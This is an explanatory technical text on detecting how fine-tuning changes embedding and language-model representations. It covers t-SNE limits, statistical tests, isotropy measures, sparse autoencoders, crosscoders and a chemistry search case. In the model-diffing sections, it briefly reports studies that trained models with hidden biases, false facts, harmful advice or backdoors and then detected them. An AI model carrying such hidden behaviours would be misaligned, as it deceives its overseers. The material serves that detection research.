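The silhouette score measures how well clusters are separated. For each item, it is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, where a is the average distance to the other items in its own cluster and b is the average distance to items in the nearest other cluster. Suppose all squared distances are 1 within two clusters and 4 between them, so the distances are 1 and 2 and the score is 0.5. Adding 100 to every squared distance changes the distances to 10.05 and 10.20 and lowers the score to 0.01, but the t-SNE map stays the same.

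Bergam and colleagues show that when all items are almost equally far apart, as is common in high-dimensional data, tiny changes in the distances can produce a completely different map. So two very different maps don't prove that fine-tuning changed much.

t-SNE also hides outliers. Bergam and colleagues prove a limit on how far from the rest any t-SNE map can place a single point, however far away the item really is. In a map of 5,050 bank customers, t-SNE mixed the 50 fraudulent ones with the others, although they were outliers in the original data. Principal component analysis (PCA), which draws the two directions with the most variation, mostly kept them apart. In a test with RoBERTa embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles, adding 1,100 distant outliers left the topic clusters in the t-SNE map intact, but 220 specially placed points could halve its silhouette score. Such points do damage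 by becoming the nearest neighbour of many others. A few very generic texts in a comparison set might have a similar effect.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from What You Retrieve*, used t-SNE to judge whether training had damaged a shopping search model. They trained only the part that embeds queries, rewarding it when a second model rated the retrieved products as relevant. One version also pushed queries away from poorly rated products. In a three-dimensional t-SNE map of a few hundred queries from six categories, this version's clusters were more scattered, which they took to confirm that the training had distorted the space. Their preferred version's clusters were also slightly more scattered, but they interpreted this as a useful adjustment.

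Their search results are much better evidence than the map. The share of all relevant products that the model placed in its first five results fell from 79% to 65% in the version that pushed queries away, and rose to 86% in the preferred version. The map can't show how much the first version's clusters spread or whether the spreading caused its worse results. The ratio of within-class to between-class variation in the original vectors would have measured the spread directly.

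Maps are still useful for an overview and for generating ideas. Boggust and colleagues use PCA by default because it gives the same map every time, although it can't show changes in directions it doesn't plot. In the sentiment case, the PCA map showed that the most changed words had moved to the edges, with positive words on one side and negative ones on the other. For methods with random starting points, drawing several maps of the same vectors helps. One user of Emblaze drew five maps of the same mammogram images and trusted only the groups that stayed together in all of them.

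It also helps to know which words determine a text's place on the map. *Visualizing Spatial Semantics of Dimensionally Reduced Text Embeddings* (Liu, North and Faust, 2024) presents a way to calculate how much each word affects a document's coordinates. The paper maps research articles about COVID-19 with a general and a fine-tuned BERT. For one article, the word "smoking" stood out on the fine-tuned map. This suggests that the word is worth investigating, but any hypothesis about it still needs testing on the original vectors.

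Without such aids, a map often only confirms what people already know. One expert whom Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed said that what t-SNE shows "is interpretable, because you've already interpreted it before".

### The chance of missing a change

How likely is someone to find a change by checking random items? If m of N items changed and someone checks n at random, the chance of finding at least one changed item is approximately

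1 − (1 − n/N)^m

Suppose 20 of 10,000 words changed. Checking 50 random words gives about a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.995²⁰) of finding at least one of them. Raising that chance to 95% requires checking about 1,400 words, which would still reveal only about three of the 20 on average.

If all 20 changed words are among the first 200 in the sorted list, reading those 200 is enough. But nobody knows in advance where the changed words are, so it also helps to check a random sample of the unread ones. Suppose someone reads the first 200 words, then checks 300 random ones from the other 9,800 and finds no change. Even if 96 of the unread words had changed, a sample of 300 would miss them all about 5% of the time. A sample of this size with no changes therefore rules out widespread change, but not a few dozen changed words.

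Having two people search separately gives another estimate of how many changed words were missed. If one finds 12, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10/6 = 20. Together they have found 16 different words, so about 4 are missing. This assumes that each person is equally likely to find a word whether or not the other found it. In practice both will find the obvious changes, so the true number missed is probably higher.

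All these calculations also assume that people recognise a change when they see one. Someone who sees "stingy" among the neighbours of "generous" and doesn't find it odd would count "generous" as unchanged.

### What sorting can't catch

Sorting only covers items in the comparison set. In the sentiment case, the set came from the 5,000 most frequent words in the reviews. Boggust and colleagues left out 109 of them because fastText had no vectors for them. The vectors for those words started as all zeros, so their final values came entirely from training on the film reviews. The set also left out rarer words, including all those whose vectors training never updated, which can cause problems like that of "Television".

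With a transformer, a comparison set that includes every word can still miss a change, because the change may affect only certain combinations of words, such as phrases like "electric car" in the study by Mohr and colleagues. A vocabulary of 5,000 words has about 12.5 million pairs, so any comparison set can cover only a small fraction of the possible phrases.

Averaging a word's vectors can also hide a change in one of its meanings. Suppose 90% of a word's occurrences have one meaning, with the vector (1, 0), and 10% have another, with the vector (0, 1). The average is (0.9, 0.1). If fine-tuning reverses the second vector to (0, −1), the average becomes (0.9, −0.1), and its cosine with the old average is still 0.98. Encoding the word in separate sentences and scoring each occurrence would show the reversal. This isn't possible with a table that stores only one vector per word.

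Finally, neighbour overlap depends only on which items are closest. Adding the same amount to all squared distances, as in the t-SNE example, preserves the order of the neighbours, so every item would have an overlap of 1 even though the clusters had almost disappeared. Detecting this requires a measure of the distances themselves, such as within-class variation.

### False alarms

Checking every item reduces the chance of missing a change but produces more false alarms. Suppose again that 20 of 10,000 words changed, and that a statistical test with the usual 5% threshold catches all 20. The test will also flag about 499 of the 9,980 unchanged words by chance, so 96% of the flagged words will be false alarms.

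The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits this share. It sorts the p-values of all m tests from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

k-th smallest p-value ≤ 0.05 × k/m

The first k words then count as changed. If the tests are independent, at most 5% of the words on such lists will be false alarms on average.

Liu, Medlar and Głowacka (2021), in *Statistically Significant Detection of Semantic Shifts using Contextual Word Embeddings*, applied this to posts from a forum for Liverpool Football Club fans. The word "shovel" occurred five times in posts from 2011–2013 and 35 times in posts from 2017. The cosine distance between BERT's average vectors for the two periods was 0.104. To see how often chance produces such a distance, they repeatedly divided the 40 occurrences at random into groups of five and 35. The distance between the random groups' averages was at least as large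 in 2.12% of the divisions (p = 0.0212).

The measured shift of "shovel" had a p-value of 0.0212, which would count as significant on its own. But Liu, Medlar and Głowacka tested 97 words, and the adjusted p-value was 0.0605, above the usual 0.05 threshold (0.0212 × 97/34, which would put "shovel" 34th when the words are sorted by p-value). Del Tredici and colleagues, who first studied these words, had attributed the small shift to metaphorical use of "shovel". Liu, Medlar and Głowacka reply that there is too little evidence of any shift to explain. The word may still have changed meaning, because a rare word can change without leaving enough evidence to detect it, and some of the words were very rare in the earlier posts, where "dank" and "roast" occurred only once each.

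That test compares two sets of texts in a single model. For a general and a fine-tuned model, the texts are the same and much of the noise comes from training, so the p-values have to come from control runs. But R control runs can't give a p-value below 1/(R + 1). For 20 words out of 10,000 to pass the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, each needs a p-value of at most 0.05 × 20/10,000 = 0.0001, which would take 9,999 control runs.

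A practical alternative is to compare the number of changed words with that in a control. Suppose 300 words keep at most one of their ten neighbours between the general and the fine-tuned model, and 60 words do so between two fine-tuned runs with different seeds. Then roughly 20% (60/300) of the 300 words may be false alarms. This doesn't show which words they are, but more runs with other seeds would help.

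### Planting a change on purpose

The best way to find out what a search misses is to plant a known association in the training data, fine-tune the model, and check whether the search detects it.

Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, did this with Amazon reviews. They removed reviews from the training data until every remaining one with "book" was positive and every one with "movie" was negative. Then they fine-tuned RoBERTa on the rest. These are some of the two words' nearest neighbours:

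| Word | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| movie | film, music, online, picture | baffled, flawed, overwhelmed, disappointing |
| book | cook, store, feel, meat | benefited, perfect, reassured, amazingly |

To measure this, they used a separate model, trained on unfiltered reviews, to rate how positive each word's 100 nearest neighbours were. For "movie", the ratings of the old and new neighbours differed by an average of 67.4 percentage points. For "film", which had no planted association, the difference was 0.03. When they fine-tuned on unfiltered reviews instead, the difference for "movie" was 0.09, so the planted association caused the change.

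An ordinary accuracy test could easily have missed the problem. The model was right on 95.7% of test reviews filtered in the same way, but on only 53.3% of unfiltered reviews containing "book" or "movie", which is hardly better than guessing.

Chew and colleagues also planted weaker associations, with 80% or 90% of the reviews on one side. The two words still moved apart, one towards positive words and the other towards negative words, more clearly at 90%. But the evidence comes from t-SNE maps, so it's uncertain how large these changes were.

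In this test the researchers knew which words to look up. To find associations they hadn't planted, they ranked all of the roughly 50,000 tokens in RoBERTa's vocabulary by the same score, and three people judged whether the top ones were misleading cues. In data on toxic comments, the top word was "Canada". Fine-tuning had moved it from near other countries to near "hypocrisy" and "ridiculous", because 94% of the comments that mentioned it were labelled toxic. Across three data sets, the judges accepted five or six of the top ten words and 40 to 53% of the top 50. So about half of the top 50 were false alarms, and there is no way to tell how many real cues ranked lower.

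Liu, Medlar and Głowacka measured how many planted changes their method missed. They drew two random samples of sentences from the 2017 forum posts and planted 500 changes in meaning by copying sentences and replacing one word with another in the copies. About 31,000 words occurred in both samples. In each of ten repetitions, their method flagged between 177 and 189 words after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. At least 96% of the top 177 were planted, so there were few false alarms, but the method missed more than 60% of the planted changes. Some were too small for any method to find, because the replacement might occur in only one sentence.

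Without the correction, the method flagged at least 335 words in each repetition. At least 86% of the top 335 were planted, so it found more than half of the 500 planted words. But it made more mistakes at the top of the list, where only 71% of the first ten words were planted, compared with nearly all after the correction. Someone who can check a few hundred words by hand may prefer the longer list.

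The closest example of searching for fine-tuning changes without knowing what to look for comes from language models that generate text. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares how likely each possible next word is under the original and fine-tuned models, and ranks words by how often their change in likelihood is among the largest. In models trained to have hidden biases, a single pass found words related to about a third of the biases. The method uses predictions rather than embeddings, so a sorted list of neighbour overlaps could do better or worse.

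Planted changes may also be easier to find than real ones. Most tests of methods for detecting changes in word meaning plant a change by replacing a word with an unrelated one. For example, *Statistically Significant Detection of Linguistic Change* (2014) replaces "location" with "equation". According to *Simulating Lexical Semantic Change from Sense-Annotated Data* (2020), real changes are often subtler. A procedure therefore probably finds a smaller share of real changes than of planted ones.

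For a sentiment model, a planted test could work like this:

1. Choose 20 neutral words, such as "Tuesday" or "trailer", and for each a control word of similar frequency.
2. Filter or copy training reviews so that each chosen word occurs mostly in positive or mostly in negative ones. Use different strengths, for example 70%, 80% and 90%.
3. Copy reviews with the control words too, keeping the balance of labels the same.
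4. Fine-tune a separate model on these data, keeping all other settings the same.
5. Give both models to someone who doesn't know the words, and have them run the whole procedure.
6. Count how many of the planted words and how many of the control words they report.

The control words are needed because copying reviews makes a word more frequent, and the increase in frequency alone can change its vector. *Time-Out* (2019) controlled for this by pairing 356 words whose meaning had been changed artificially with 356 stable words that became more frequent by the same amount.

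If the person finds 14 of the 20 planted words, the procedure catches an estimated 70% of such changes, with a 95% interval from 46% to 88%. The detection rate at each association strength is more useful than the overall rate. For example, a procedure that finds every association at 90% strength and none at 70% would have caught "book" and "movie", but it could easily miss a word like "generous" if only a modest majority of the reviews containing it were negative.

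## Finding the directions along which the space changed

A list of changed words doesn't show what the changes have in common. In the nine-word example, five words moved, all up or down the same line. Finding that line would explain all five changes and show that "generous" moved the same way as "bad" and "awful". A real embedding space has hundreds of dimensions, and such a line is one direction in it.

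### How evenly the vectors spread

Much of the research on directions starts with isotropy, the degree to which vectors spread evenly over all directions. The most common measure is the mean cosine similarity between randomly chosen pairs of vectors. If it is close to 1, nearly all the vectors point in about the same direction.

Mu and Viswanath proposed a second measure. It uses the principal directions of the space, which are perpendicular to one another and ordered by how much the vectors vary along them. For each principal direction u, of length 1, it computes

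F(u) = Σ exp(u · wᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the vectors wᵢ. The score is the smallest F(u) divided by the largest, so it is 1 for a perfectly even space and close to 0 for a very uneven one.

The third measure, effective rank, estimates how many directions the vectors use. If pᵢ is the share of the total variance along the i-th principal direction,

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Vectors that vary equally along ten directions and not at all along the others have an effective rank of 10.

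To see what each measure misses, suppose a quarter of all texts lie at each of the points (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The table shows what happens to the scores when the space changes:

| Change | Mean cosine | Mu and Viswanath | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.53 | 1.65 |
| All vectors twice as long | 0 | 0.17 | 1.65 |
| (10, 0) added to every vector | 0.995 | below 0.0001 | 1.65 |
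| First number ten times as large | 0 | below 0.0001 | 1.02 |
| The two numbers swapped | 0 | 0.53 | 1.65 |

Mean cosine detects the shift in the third row but misses the stretching in the fourth row, which leaves almost all the variation along a single line. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) likewise objects that the mean cosine approaches 1 whenever the average vector is far from the origin, whatever the shape of the cloud. Mean cosine is still worth reporting for a search system that ranks by cosine, because a shift like this brings all the cosines closer together.

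Mu and Viswanath's score changes even when the only difference is that all the vectors get longer. Effective rank, like CKA, doesn't change when the vectors all get longer or shift. None of the three measures detects the swap in the last row, because none depends on which direction the vectors vary along.

Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, argue that isotropy should depend only on how the variance is distributed, and they propose a score with seven steps. The steps simplify to

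IsoScore = (D − 1) / (d − 1)

where d is the number of coordinates and D is the number of directions from the formula for chance CKA, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ². In the nine-word example, D rises from 1.13 to 1.94, so IsoScore rises from 0.13 to 0.94.

D is also a kind of effective rank. For the four points, it gives 1.47 instead of 1.65. Mohr and colleagues describe a version based on standard deviations instead of variances, and it gives 1.89. Effective ranks from different papers are therefore comparable only if they were computed with the same formula.

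### Removing the strongest directions

A few years ago, many researchers thought that isotropy made embeddings better, so fine-tuning might work by making the space more even. Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space*, tested this on BERT and RoBERTa. They fine-tuned both models to judge how similar two sentences are, using the cosine of the averaged token vectors as the judgement. The table gives the rank correlation with human ratings, multiplied by 100:

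| Vectors | BERT, general | BERT, fine-tuned | RoBERTa, general | RoBERTa, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 54.1 | 84.4 | 34.0 | 81.1 |
| Centred | 59.7 | 84.9 | 37.7 | 81.3 |
| Centred, without the 12 strongest directions | 69.2 | 82.1 | 66.0 | 79.7 |
| Centred, without the 700 weakest of 768 | – | 82.9 | – | 78.6 |

Fine-tuning improved BERT by 30 points, but its score on Mu and Viswanath's measure of isotropy only rose from 0.00001 to 0.004, still very far from 1, the score of a perfectly isotropic space. RoBERTa's score rose from 0.000003 to 0.0003 with the original vectors but fell from 0.08 to 0.006 with centred ones. Greater isotropy therefore can't explain the improvement.

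Removing the 12 strongest directions helped both general models and hurt both fine-tuned ones. Rajaee and Pilehvar conclude that the strongest directions in the general model mostly hold information that doesn't help with similarity, and that fine-tuning concentrates task information in them. They see the small loss from removing the 700 weakest directions as further support.

The first result is good evidence that the content of the strongest directions changed. The second is weaker, because a cosine adds up products over all directions, and those with little variance contribute little to it in any model. Removing them from the general model might have been just as harmless, but the table doesn't report this. In RoBERTa, removing the 700 weakest directions did slightly more damage than removing the 12 strongest. The fine-tuned BERT still scored 82.1 without its 12 strongest directions, so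 the remaining directions also contain most of what it needs for the task.

Later work found that the answer depends on the model. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) fine-tuned eight models on five binary classification tasks. They studied single coordinates instead of principal directions, and called a coordinate an outlier if its variance was at least five times the average. Many coordinates were outliers both before and after fine-tuning. In GPT-2 and RoBERTa, some coordinates were outliers for every task and every random seed.

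They then classified texts using only the coordinate with the highest variance and a single cut-off value. For film reviews (SST-2), this worked almost as well as the full model in GPT-2, with 91.7% correct compared with 91.8%. In BERT, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 77.6%, and in RoBERTa from 94.4% to 63.9%. Sometimes a coordinate with lower variance works better. On the task of judging whether a sentence answers a question, BERT lost more than a fifth of its accuracy with the highest-variance coordinate, but only 0.56% with the fifth-highest.

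The direction with the most variance after fine-tuning may not be the one along which the space changed most. Fine-tuning stretches the space along the classifier's weight vector w, but other directions may have had far more variance to begin with. In the nine-word example, the direction with the most variance after training still mainly separates judgement words from topic words, the gap that also dominated CKA.

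### Does contrastive training enlarge the space?

Mohr and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning rearranges a space without expanding it. Their evidence is that the effective rank stayed at 247. They also argue on theoretical grounds that any improvement must come from rearranging the existing space, because the embedding has the same number of coordinates before and after training, and contrastive training only pulls pairs together or pushes them apart.

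The proof allows the effective rank to stay about the same, but it doesn't rule out a rise. The fixed number of coordinates, here 768, only sets an upper limit on the effective rank, and 247 is well below that limit. With the four-layer average, the effective rank rose from 177 to 194 even after training without the deliberately wrong definitions. According to the paper, wrong definitions expand the effective rank, which is hard to reconcile with the general principle.

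The choice of model may also matter. Their model had already been trained on a billion sentence pairs before they fine-tuned it, so fine-tuning may have had little left to improve. A model like BERT might behave differently.

The effective rank can also stay constant when the model starts using different directions, as the swapped coordinates illustrated. A more direct test is to predict the fine-tuned vectors from the general ones with a linear formula and check the predictions on new texts. If training only rotated and stretched the old space, the predictions would be perfect. In the nine-word example, the old coordinates explain only 27% of the variation in the new second coordinate, and the rest depends on which reviews the words occurred in. This test needs many more texts than coordinates, or the formula will fit by chance.

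Mean cosine also fell in the chemistry study by Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues, but neither mean cosine nor effective rank identifies what changed. To find that, we need to look at how the embeddings moved.

### Subtracting one model from the other

If G(x) is a text's embedding in the general model and F(x) its embedding in the fine-tuned one, the difference vector is

δ(x) = F(x) − G(x)

A search for unknown changes can then go as follows:

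1. Compute δ(x) for every text in the comparison set.
2. Average the difference vectors. The average is the shift that all texts share.
3. Subtract the average from each difference vector and find the principal directions of what remains.
4. For each of the first few directions, read the texts that moved furthest along it in either sense.

For the nine words, the average move is only (0, −0.17), because the upward and downward moves nearly cancel. The first principal direction is (0, 1), and it accounts for all the remaining variation. "Good" and "nice" are at one end, and "bad", "awful" and "generous" are at the other. The method finds the sentiment direction without labels and makes it easy to see that "generous" is misplaced.

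Subtracting one model's embeddings from the other's makes sense only if their coordinates match, which Procrustes alignment can check. In the toy model with "great" and "terrible", the 90-degree rotation gives the difference vectors (−7, 1) and (−7, −1). Their average, (−7, 0), looks like a large shared shift, even though the rotation changed no cosines. If the best-fit rotation is large, it's better to apply it before subtracting.

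A change in vector length can also give misleading results. If fine-tuning made every vector 10% longer, δ(x) would be 0.1 × G(x), and the first principal direction would be the strongest direction of the general model. Scaling both spaces to the same overall size prevents this.

Every set of difference vectors has a first principal direction, even if the differences are pure noise. Repeating the fine-tuning with a different seed helps check whether the change is systematic. If so, the first principal directions from the two runs should be nearly parallel, apart from their sign. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero. Difference vectors usually occupy fewer dimensions, so somewhat higher cosines can arise by chance.

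### What an average difference can reveal

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* found that the average activation difference alone was enough to reveal the training topic in its 33 narrowly trained language models. Twenty of these models had learned false facts, six gave harmful advice, six played a guessing game with a secret word, and one preferred cats after training on lists of numbers. They were fine-tuned from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

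When the researchers translated the average difference into words, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were related to the training topic, depending on the model. They also added the average difference to the fine-tuned model's internal vectors while the model was writing, a technique called steering. The model's answers to unrelated questions then resembled the training data.

A language model then graded, from 1 to 5, how well AI agents worked out what each model had learned. A grade of 2 meant that the agent had identified the broad aim. The agents could also send test questions to both models:

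| What the agent had | Models with grade 2 or higher | Models with grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Average differences and 5 test questions | 91% | 30% |
| Average differences only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 test questions, no average differences | 39% | 1% |

To test whether the models used this shift, the researchers removed it by replacing the part of each vector that lay along the average difference with the corresponding part from the original model. All three models they tested then predicted the training texts worse, and two of them predicted ordinary web text better. The third was sensitive to replacing almost any direction, so its result is hard to interpret. The researchers conclude that the shift is a form of overfitting. If every training text is about cake, a model can lower its loss by making words about cake slightly more likely in every context.

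The other results fit this explanation. Adding just one ordinary text for every ten training texts weakened the traces considerably, and with equal numbers, the agent's average grade fell below 2. With the added texts, though, one model also learned the false facts less well. Broad training to turn a model into a chat assistant left little or no trace.

For a sentiment model, the average might therefore show that the training data were film reviews, but it could easily not reveal the change in sentiment. Positive and negative texts move in opposite directions, so their movements cancel in the average, as they nearly did for the nine words. Finding such a change requires the principal directions.

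### Splitting the difference into many features

Principal directions must be perpendicular, and there can't be more of them than the space has coordinates. So if fine-tuning made hundreds of small changes, each affecting only a few texts, one principal direction may combine several of them.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that looks for a much larger set of directions, or features, only a few of which are active for any one text. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, gives the equations for one trained on difference vectors:

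a(x) = ReLU(E δ(x) + b)

δ̂(x) = a₁(x)d₁ + a₂(x)d₂ + … + c

loss = |δ(x) − δ̂(x)|² + λ (a₁(x) + a₂(x) + …)

The table of weights E and the constants b turn a difference vector into a list of activations, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. The second line rebuilds the difference vector from the feature directions dⱼ and a constant vector c. The loss increases with the rebuilding error, and its λ term, called an L1 penalty, keeps most activations at zero. To interpret a feature, researchers read the texts on which it is most active.

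A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, rebuilds both models' vectors instead of their difference. Each feature has one activation aⱼ(x) but two directions, gⱼ for the general model and fⱼ for the fine-tuned one:

Ĝ(x) = Σ aⱼ(x) gⱼ + c_G

F̂(x) = Σ aⱼ(x) fⱼ + c_F

loss = |G(x) − Ĝ(x)|² + |F(x) − F̂(x)|² + λ Σ aⱼ(x) (|gⱼ| + |fⱼ|)

In a crosscoder, each model has its own set of directions, so the two models' coordinates don't have to match. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) uses crosscoders to compare models for this reason. The two models' vectors can even have different numbers of dimensions, as in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026), where subtracting one from the other would be impossible.

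If only the fine-tuned model uses a feature, gⱼ should shrink to zero. The usual test compares the lengths of the two directions:

r = ½ [ 1 + (|fⱼ| − |gⱼ|) / max(|fⱼ|, |gⱼ|) ]

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, count a feature as new if r is at least 0.9, lost if at most 0.1, and shared if between 0.4 and 0.6. A feature with lengths of 1 in the general model and 1.2 in the fine-tuned one has an r of 0.58, so it counts as shared. If the lengths are 0.1 and 1, r is 0.95, so the feature counts as new. These limits are conventions, and *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) fits them separately for each training run.

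### Features that only look new

Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, and its chat version. By the length test, 3,176 features appeared to be new in the chat model, but most of them also existed in the original. The researchers attribute the error to two problems caused by the L1 penalty.

The first is shrinkage. Suppose a feature is either off or active with strength 1, and its true length in one of the models is t. Training the crosscoder gives the feature the length m that minimizes (t − m)² + λm, which is m = t − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.8, a true length of 1 in the fine-tuned model becomes 0.6, and a true length of 0.4 in the general model becomes 0. The true lengths give r = 0.8, which is too low for the feature to count as new, but the shrunken lengths give r = 1.

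The second problem is that one shared feature can split in two. A shared feature with activation a adds a(|g| + |f|) to the penalty. Two separate features, one for each model, add a|g| + a|f|, which is the same amount. The penalty therefore does not favor the shared version, and the split produces one "new" and one "lost" feature where nothing changed.

To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues took each supposedly new feature and calculated how well it could explain the general model's vectors after all. They looked for the number β that minimises

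Σ |β aⱼ(x) fⱼ − G(x)|²

and divided it by the β for the fine-tuned model's vectors. A ratio near 0 means the feature really is specific to the fine-tuned model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it.

They replace the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest activations in each batch of texts. Shortening a useful direction then has no benefit, and splitting a shared feature wastes one of the limited activations. With this version, most features that looked new passed the β test, including ones for requests for harmful instructions and for false statements by the user.

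The new features also affected behaviour. The researchers fed the original model's vectors into the upper layers of the chat model and measured how far the resulting word predictions were from the chat model's own. Adding the half of the selected features with the highest r closed 50% of the gap at the start of answers, compared with 6% for the other half. In the L1 version, r did not predict which features mattered.

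Minder and colleagues acknowledge that even the improved crosscoder can't distinguish a feature that training created from an old one that has become active on different texts. In a sentiment model, a sarcasm feature that seems new might be an old one that now responds to "generous".

Crosscoders are also biased towards shared features, because a shared feature helps rebuild two vectors but takes up only one place. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, therefore compared them with a sparse autoencoder trained on difference vectors. The autoencoder's reconstruction closed 88% of the gap in predictions, compared with 60% for the crosscoder's. Kumar found that an autoencoder trained on differences was also far better than a crosscoder at isolating a planted backdoor in a smaller model. When subtraction is valid, the difference autoencoder looks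 like the better starting point.

### Crosscoders for small changes

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, tried to combine the two approaches. They reserve 80% of a crosscoder's features for differences between the models and add a term to the loss:

|δ(x) − Σ aⱼ(x) (fⱼ − gⱼ)|²

The sum includes only the reserved features, so the shared features can't account for the difference. The method also has both models answer the same general questions and runs each answer through both models, which makes small changes easier to detect.

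Delta-Crosscoder was tested on ten narrowly trained language models of the same kinds as in the earlier study. For each model, the test covered the three reserved features with the most extreme length ratios. A feature counted as a success if steering with it changed the model's behaviour in the expected way and the texts that activated it fitted the training topic. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models. An older version with designated shared features succeeded on six, and plain BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five (the paper is inconsistent about one model).

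The researchers knew what each model had learned when they judged the features, which made success easier than in a blind search. By default, they also trained the crosscoder on the fine-tuning data, though they report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference. In a separate comparison, a language model guessed the training aim from the features alone. It scored about as well as the agent given average differences, except on the model that preferred cats, where the agent did better.

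A method designed to find small differences might also produce false ones. To check, Kassem and colleagues applied it to two identical copies of a Llama model. The reserved features' length ratios, on a scale where 0.5 means equal lengths, all lay between 0.492 and 0.506, so none of the features looked new. This is reassuring, but the test is easy because the difference vectors are all exactly zero. Comparing two fine-tuning runs with different seeds would be harder, since the resulting models differ in many small ways unrelated to the task.

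### Applying this to embedding models

These studies of autoencoders and crosscoders analyze single-token vectors from text-generating language models, usually from a middle layer. None of them tests an embedding model. It is still unknown how well the methods find changes in pooled embeddings, and there are reasons to expect different results.

Principal directions are a safer choice than an autoencoder when the comparison set is small. Kassem and colleagues trained on about 200 million tokens, each with its own vectors, whereas a comparison set of 5,000 texts has only 5,000 pooled vectors per model. An autoencoder with 32 features per coordinate would have 24,576 features for 768 coordinates, or about five per text, so it could memorise the texts.

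Pooling also blurs features together. A feature that is active on one token in a text of 200 contributes only 1/200 of its strength to the average, alongside the features of all the other tokens. A solution is to train the autoencoder on the token vectors of the last layer, before pooling. If both models split a text into the same L tokens and average their vectors, then

F(x) − G(x) = (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_L) / L

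where δ₁ to δ_L are the differences for the single tokens. A feature's contribution to the change in the whole embedding is therefore its average activation times its direction. This holds exactly only before the embeddings are scaled to length 1, and only for the part of the differences that the autoencoder manages to rebuild.

An embedding model doesn't predict words, so testing whether a direction matters requires something else to measure. The replacement test from the narrow fine-tuning study carries over easily. For a direction u of length 1,

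F′(x) = F(x) − (u · δ(x)) u

gives the fine-tuned embedding with its position along u reset to the general model's. In the nine-word example, resetting (0, 1) undoes the training completely, and "generous" gets its old neighbours back. In a real model, the reset embeddings can go through the same search or classification test as the originals. If accuracy on new reviews drops, the direction carries something the task needs. If accuracy stays the same while the odd neighbours disappear, the direction is probably a side effect.

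## Testing whether the change matters: a search model tuned for chemistry

The surest way to learn whether a change in the space matters is to undo it and test the model again. Few studies do this. Most measure both the space and the model's performance, then argue that the change in the space explains the performance. The chemistry search model ChEmbed is a good test of how far that argument can go, because Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues published both sets of measurements.

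They started from nomic-embed-text-v1, a general model with 137 million parameters, and trained it contrastively on 1.7 million pairs, each containing a query and a chemistry passage. Language models wrote nearly all the queries. The figures below are for the version with the original tokenizer, unless otherwise stated.

### Two kinds of chemistry text

The comparison set had 800 paragraphs from ChemRxiv, a server for chemistry preprints, and 800 passages from encyclopedia pages, with no two passages from the same source. Before measuring any change, the researchers checked whether the general model already represented the two kinds of text differently. They reduced its vectors to 64 principal directions and trained a simple classifier to tell preprints from encyclopedia pages. It correctly classified 95.6% of held-out passages, compared with 50% for guessing. In 999 repetitions with shuffled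 labels, the classifier never did as well.

Preprint paragraphs are longer on average, and a classifier using only word and character counts reached 76.1%. The researchers therefore matched the two groups by length, which left 766 passages. Length alone then gave 47.1%, no better than chance, but the embeddings still gave 93.6%. So the general model separated the two kinds of text, and it makes sense to report results for each separately. The cause could be topic or style, or partly formatting, since the encyclopedic passages began with a page title and the preprint paragraphs didn't.

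### Three measures, three headlines

The researchers then encoded the same passages with the tuned model:

| Measure | Preprints | Encyclopedia | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine between passages | 0.570 → 0.030 | 0.517 → 0.163 | Training transformed the space, above all for preprints |
| Ten nearest neighbours kept | 35.4% | 42.7% | Training changed preprints somewhat more |
| Fifty nearest neighbours kept | 44.0% | 43.9% | Training changed both kinds of text equally |

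All three headlines describe the same two models and the same passages. The last comparison reverses in the version with the extended tokenizer, where preprints keep 49.7% of their fifty neighbours and encyclopedic passages keep 46.0%.

The fall in mean cosine looks the most dramatic, but much of it could come from a single component that all the passages had in common. For many vectors of length 1 with the average vector μ,

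mean cosine ≈ |μ|²

so the average vector of the preprints shrank from a length of about 0.75 to 0.17. Such a change can leave search results almost untouched. Subtracting the same vector from every passage lowers each passage's dot product with a given query by the same amount, which keeps the results in the same order. The order can change only when the passages are scaled back to length 1.

The neighbour figures are far above chance, which would give at most about 1% for ten neighbours and 6% for fifty. But the study has no second run with another seed, so there is no noise level to compare them with.

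Linear CKA agreed with the ten-neighbour result, but Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues drew no conclusions from it because its confidence intervals were strongly biased. They used the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws 800 passages with replacement from the original 800 and recomputes the score. Each draw contains only about 506 different passages, and the rest are repeats. These repeats are a likely cause of the bias, because a repeated passage matches its copy perfectly in both models, which makes the two spaces look more alike.

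### What happened to the scores

All the scores in this table run from 0 to 1:

| Test | General model | ChEmbed |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint search | 0.781 | 0.879 |
| Encyclopedic chemistry search | 0.728 | 0.672 |
| General search, ten tasks | 0.544 | 0.467 |
| Chemistry clustering | 0.607 | 0.508 |
| Chemistry classification | 0.838 | 0.807 |
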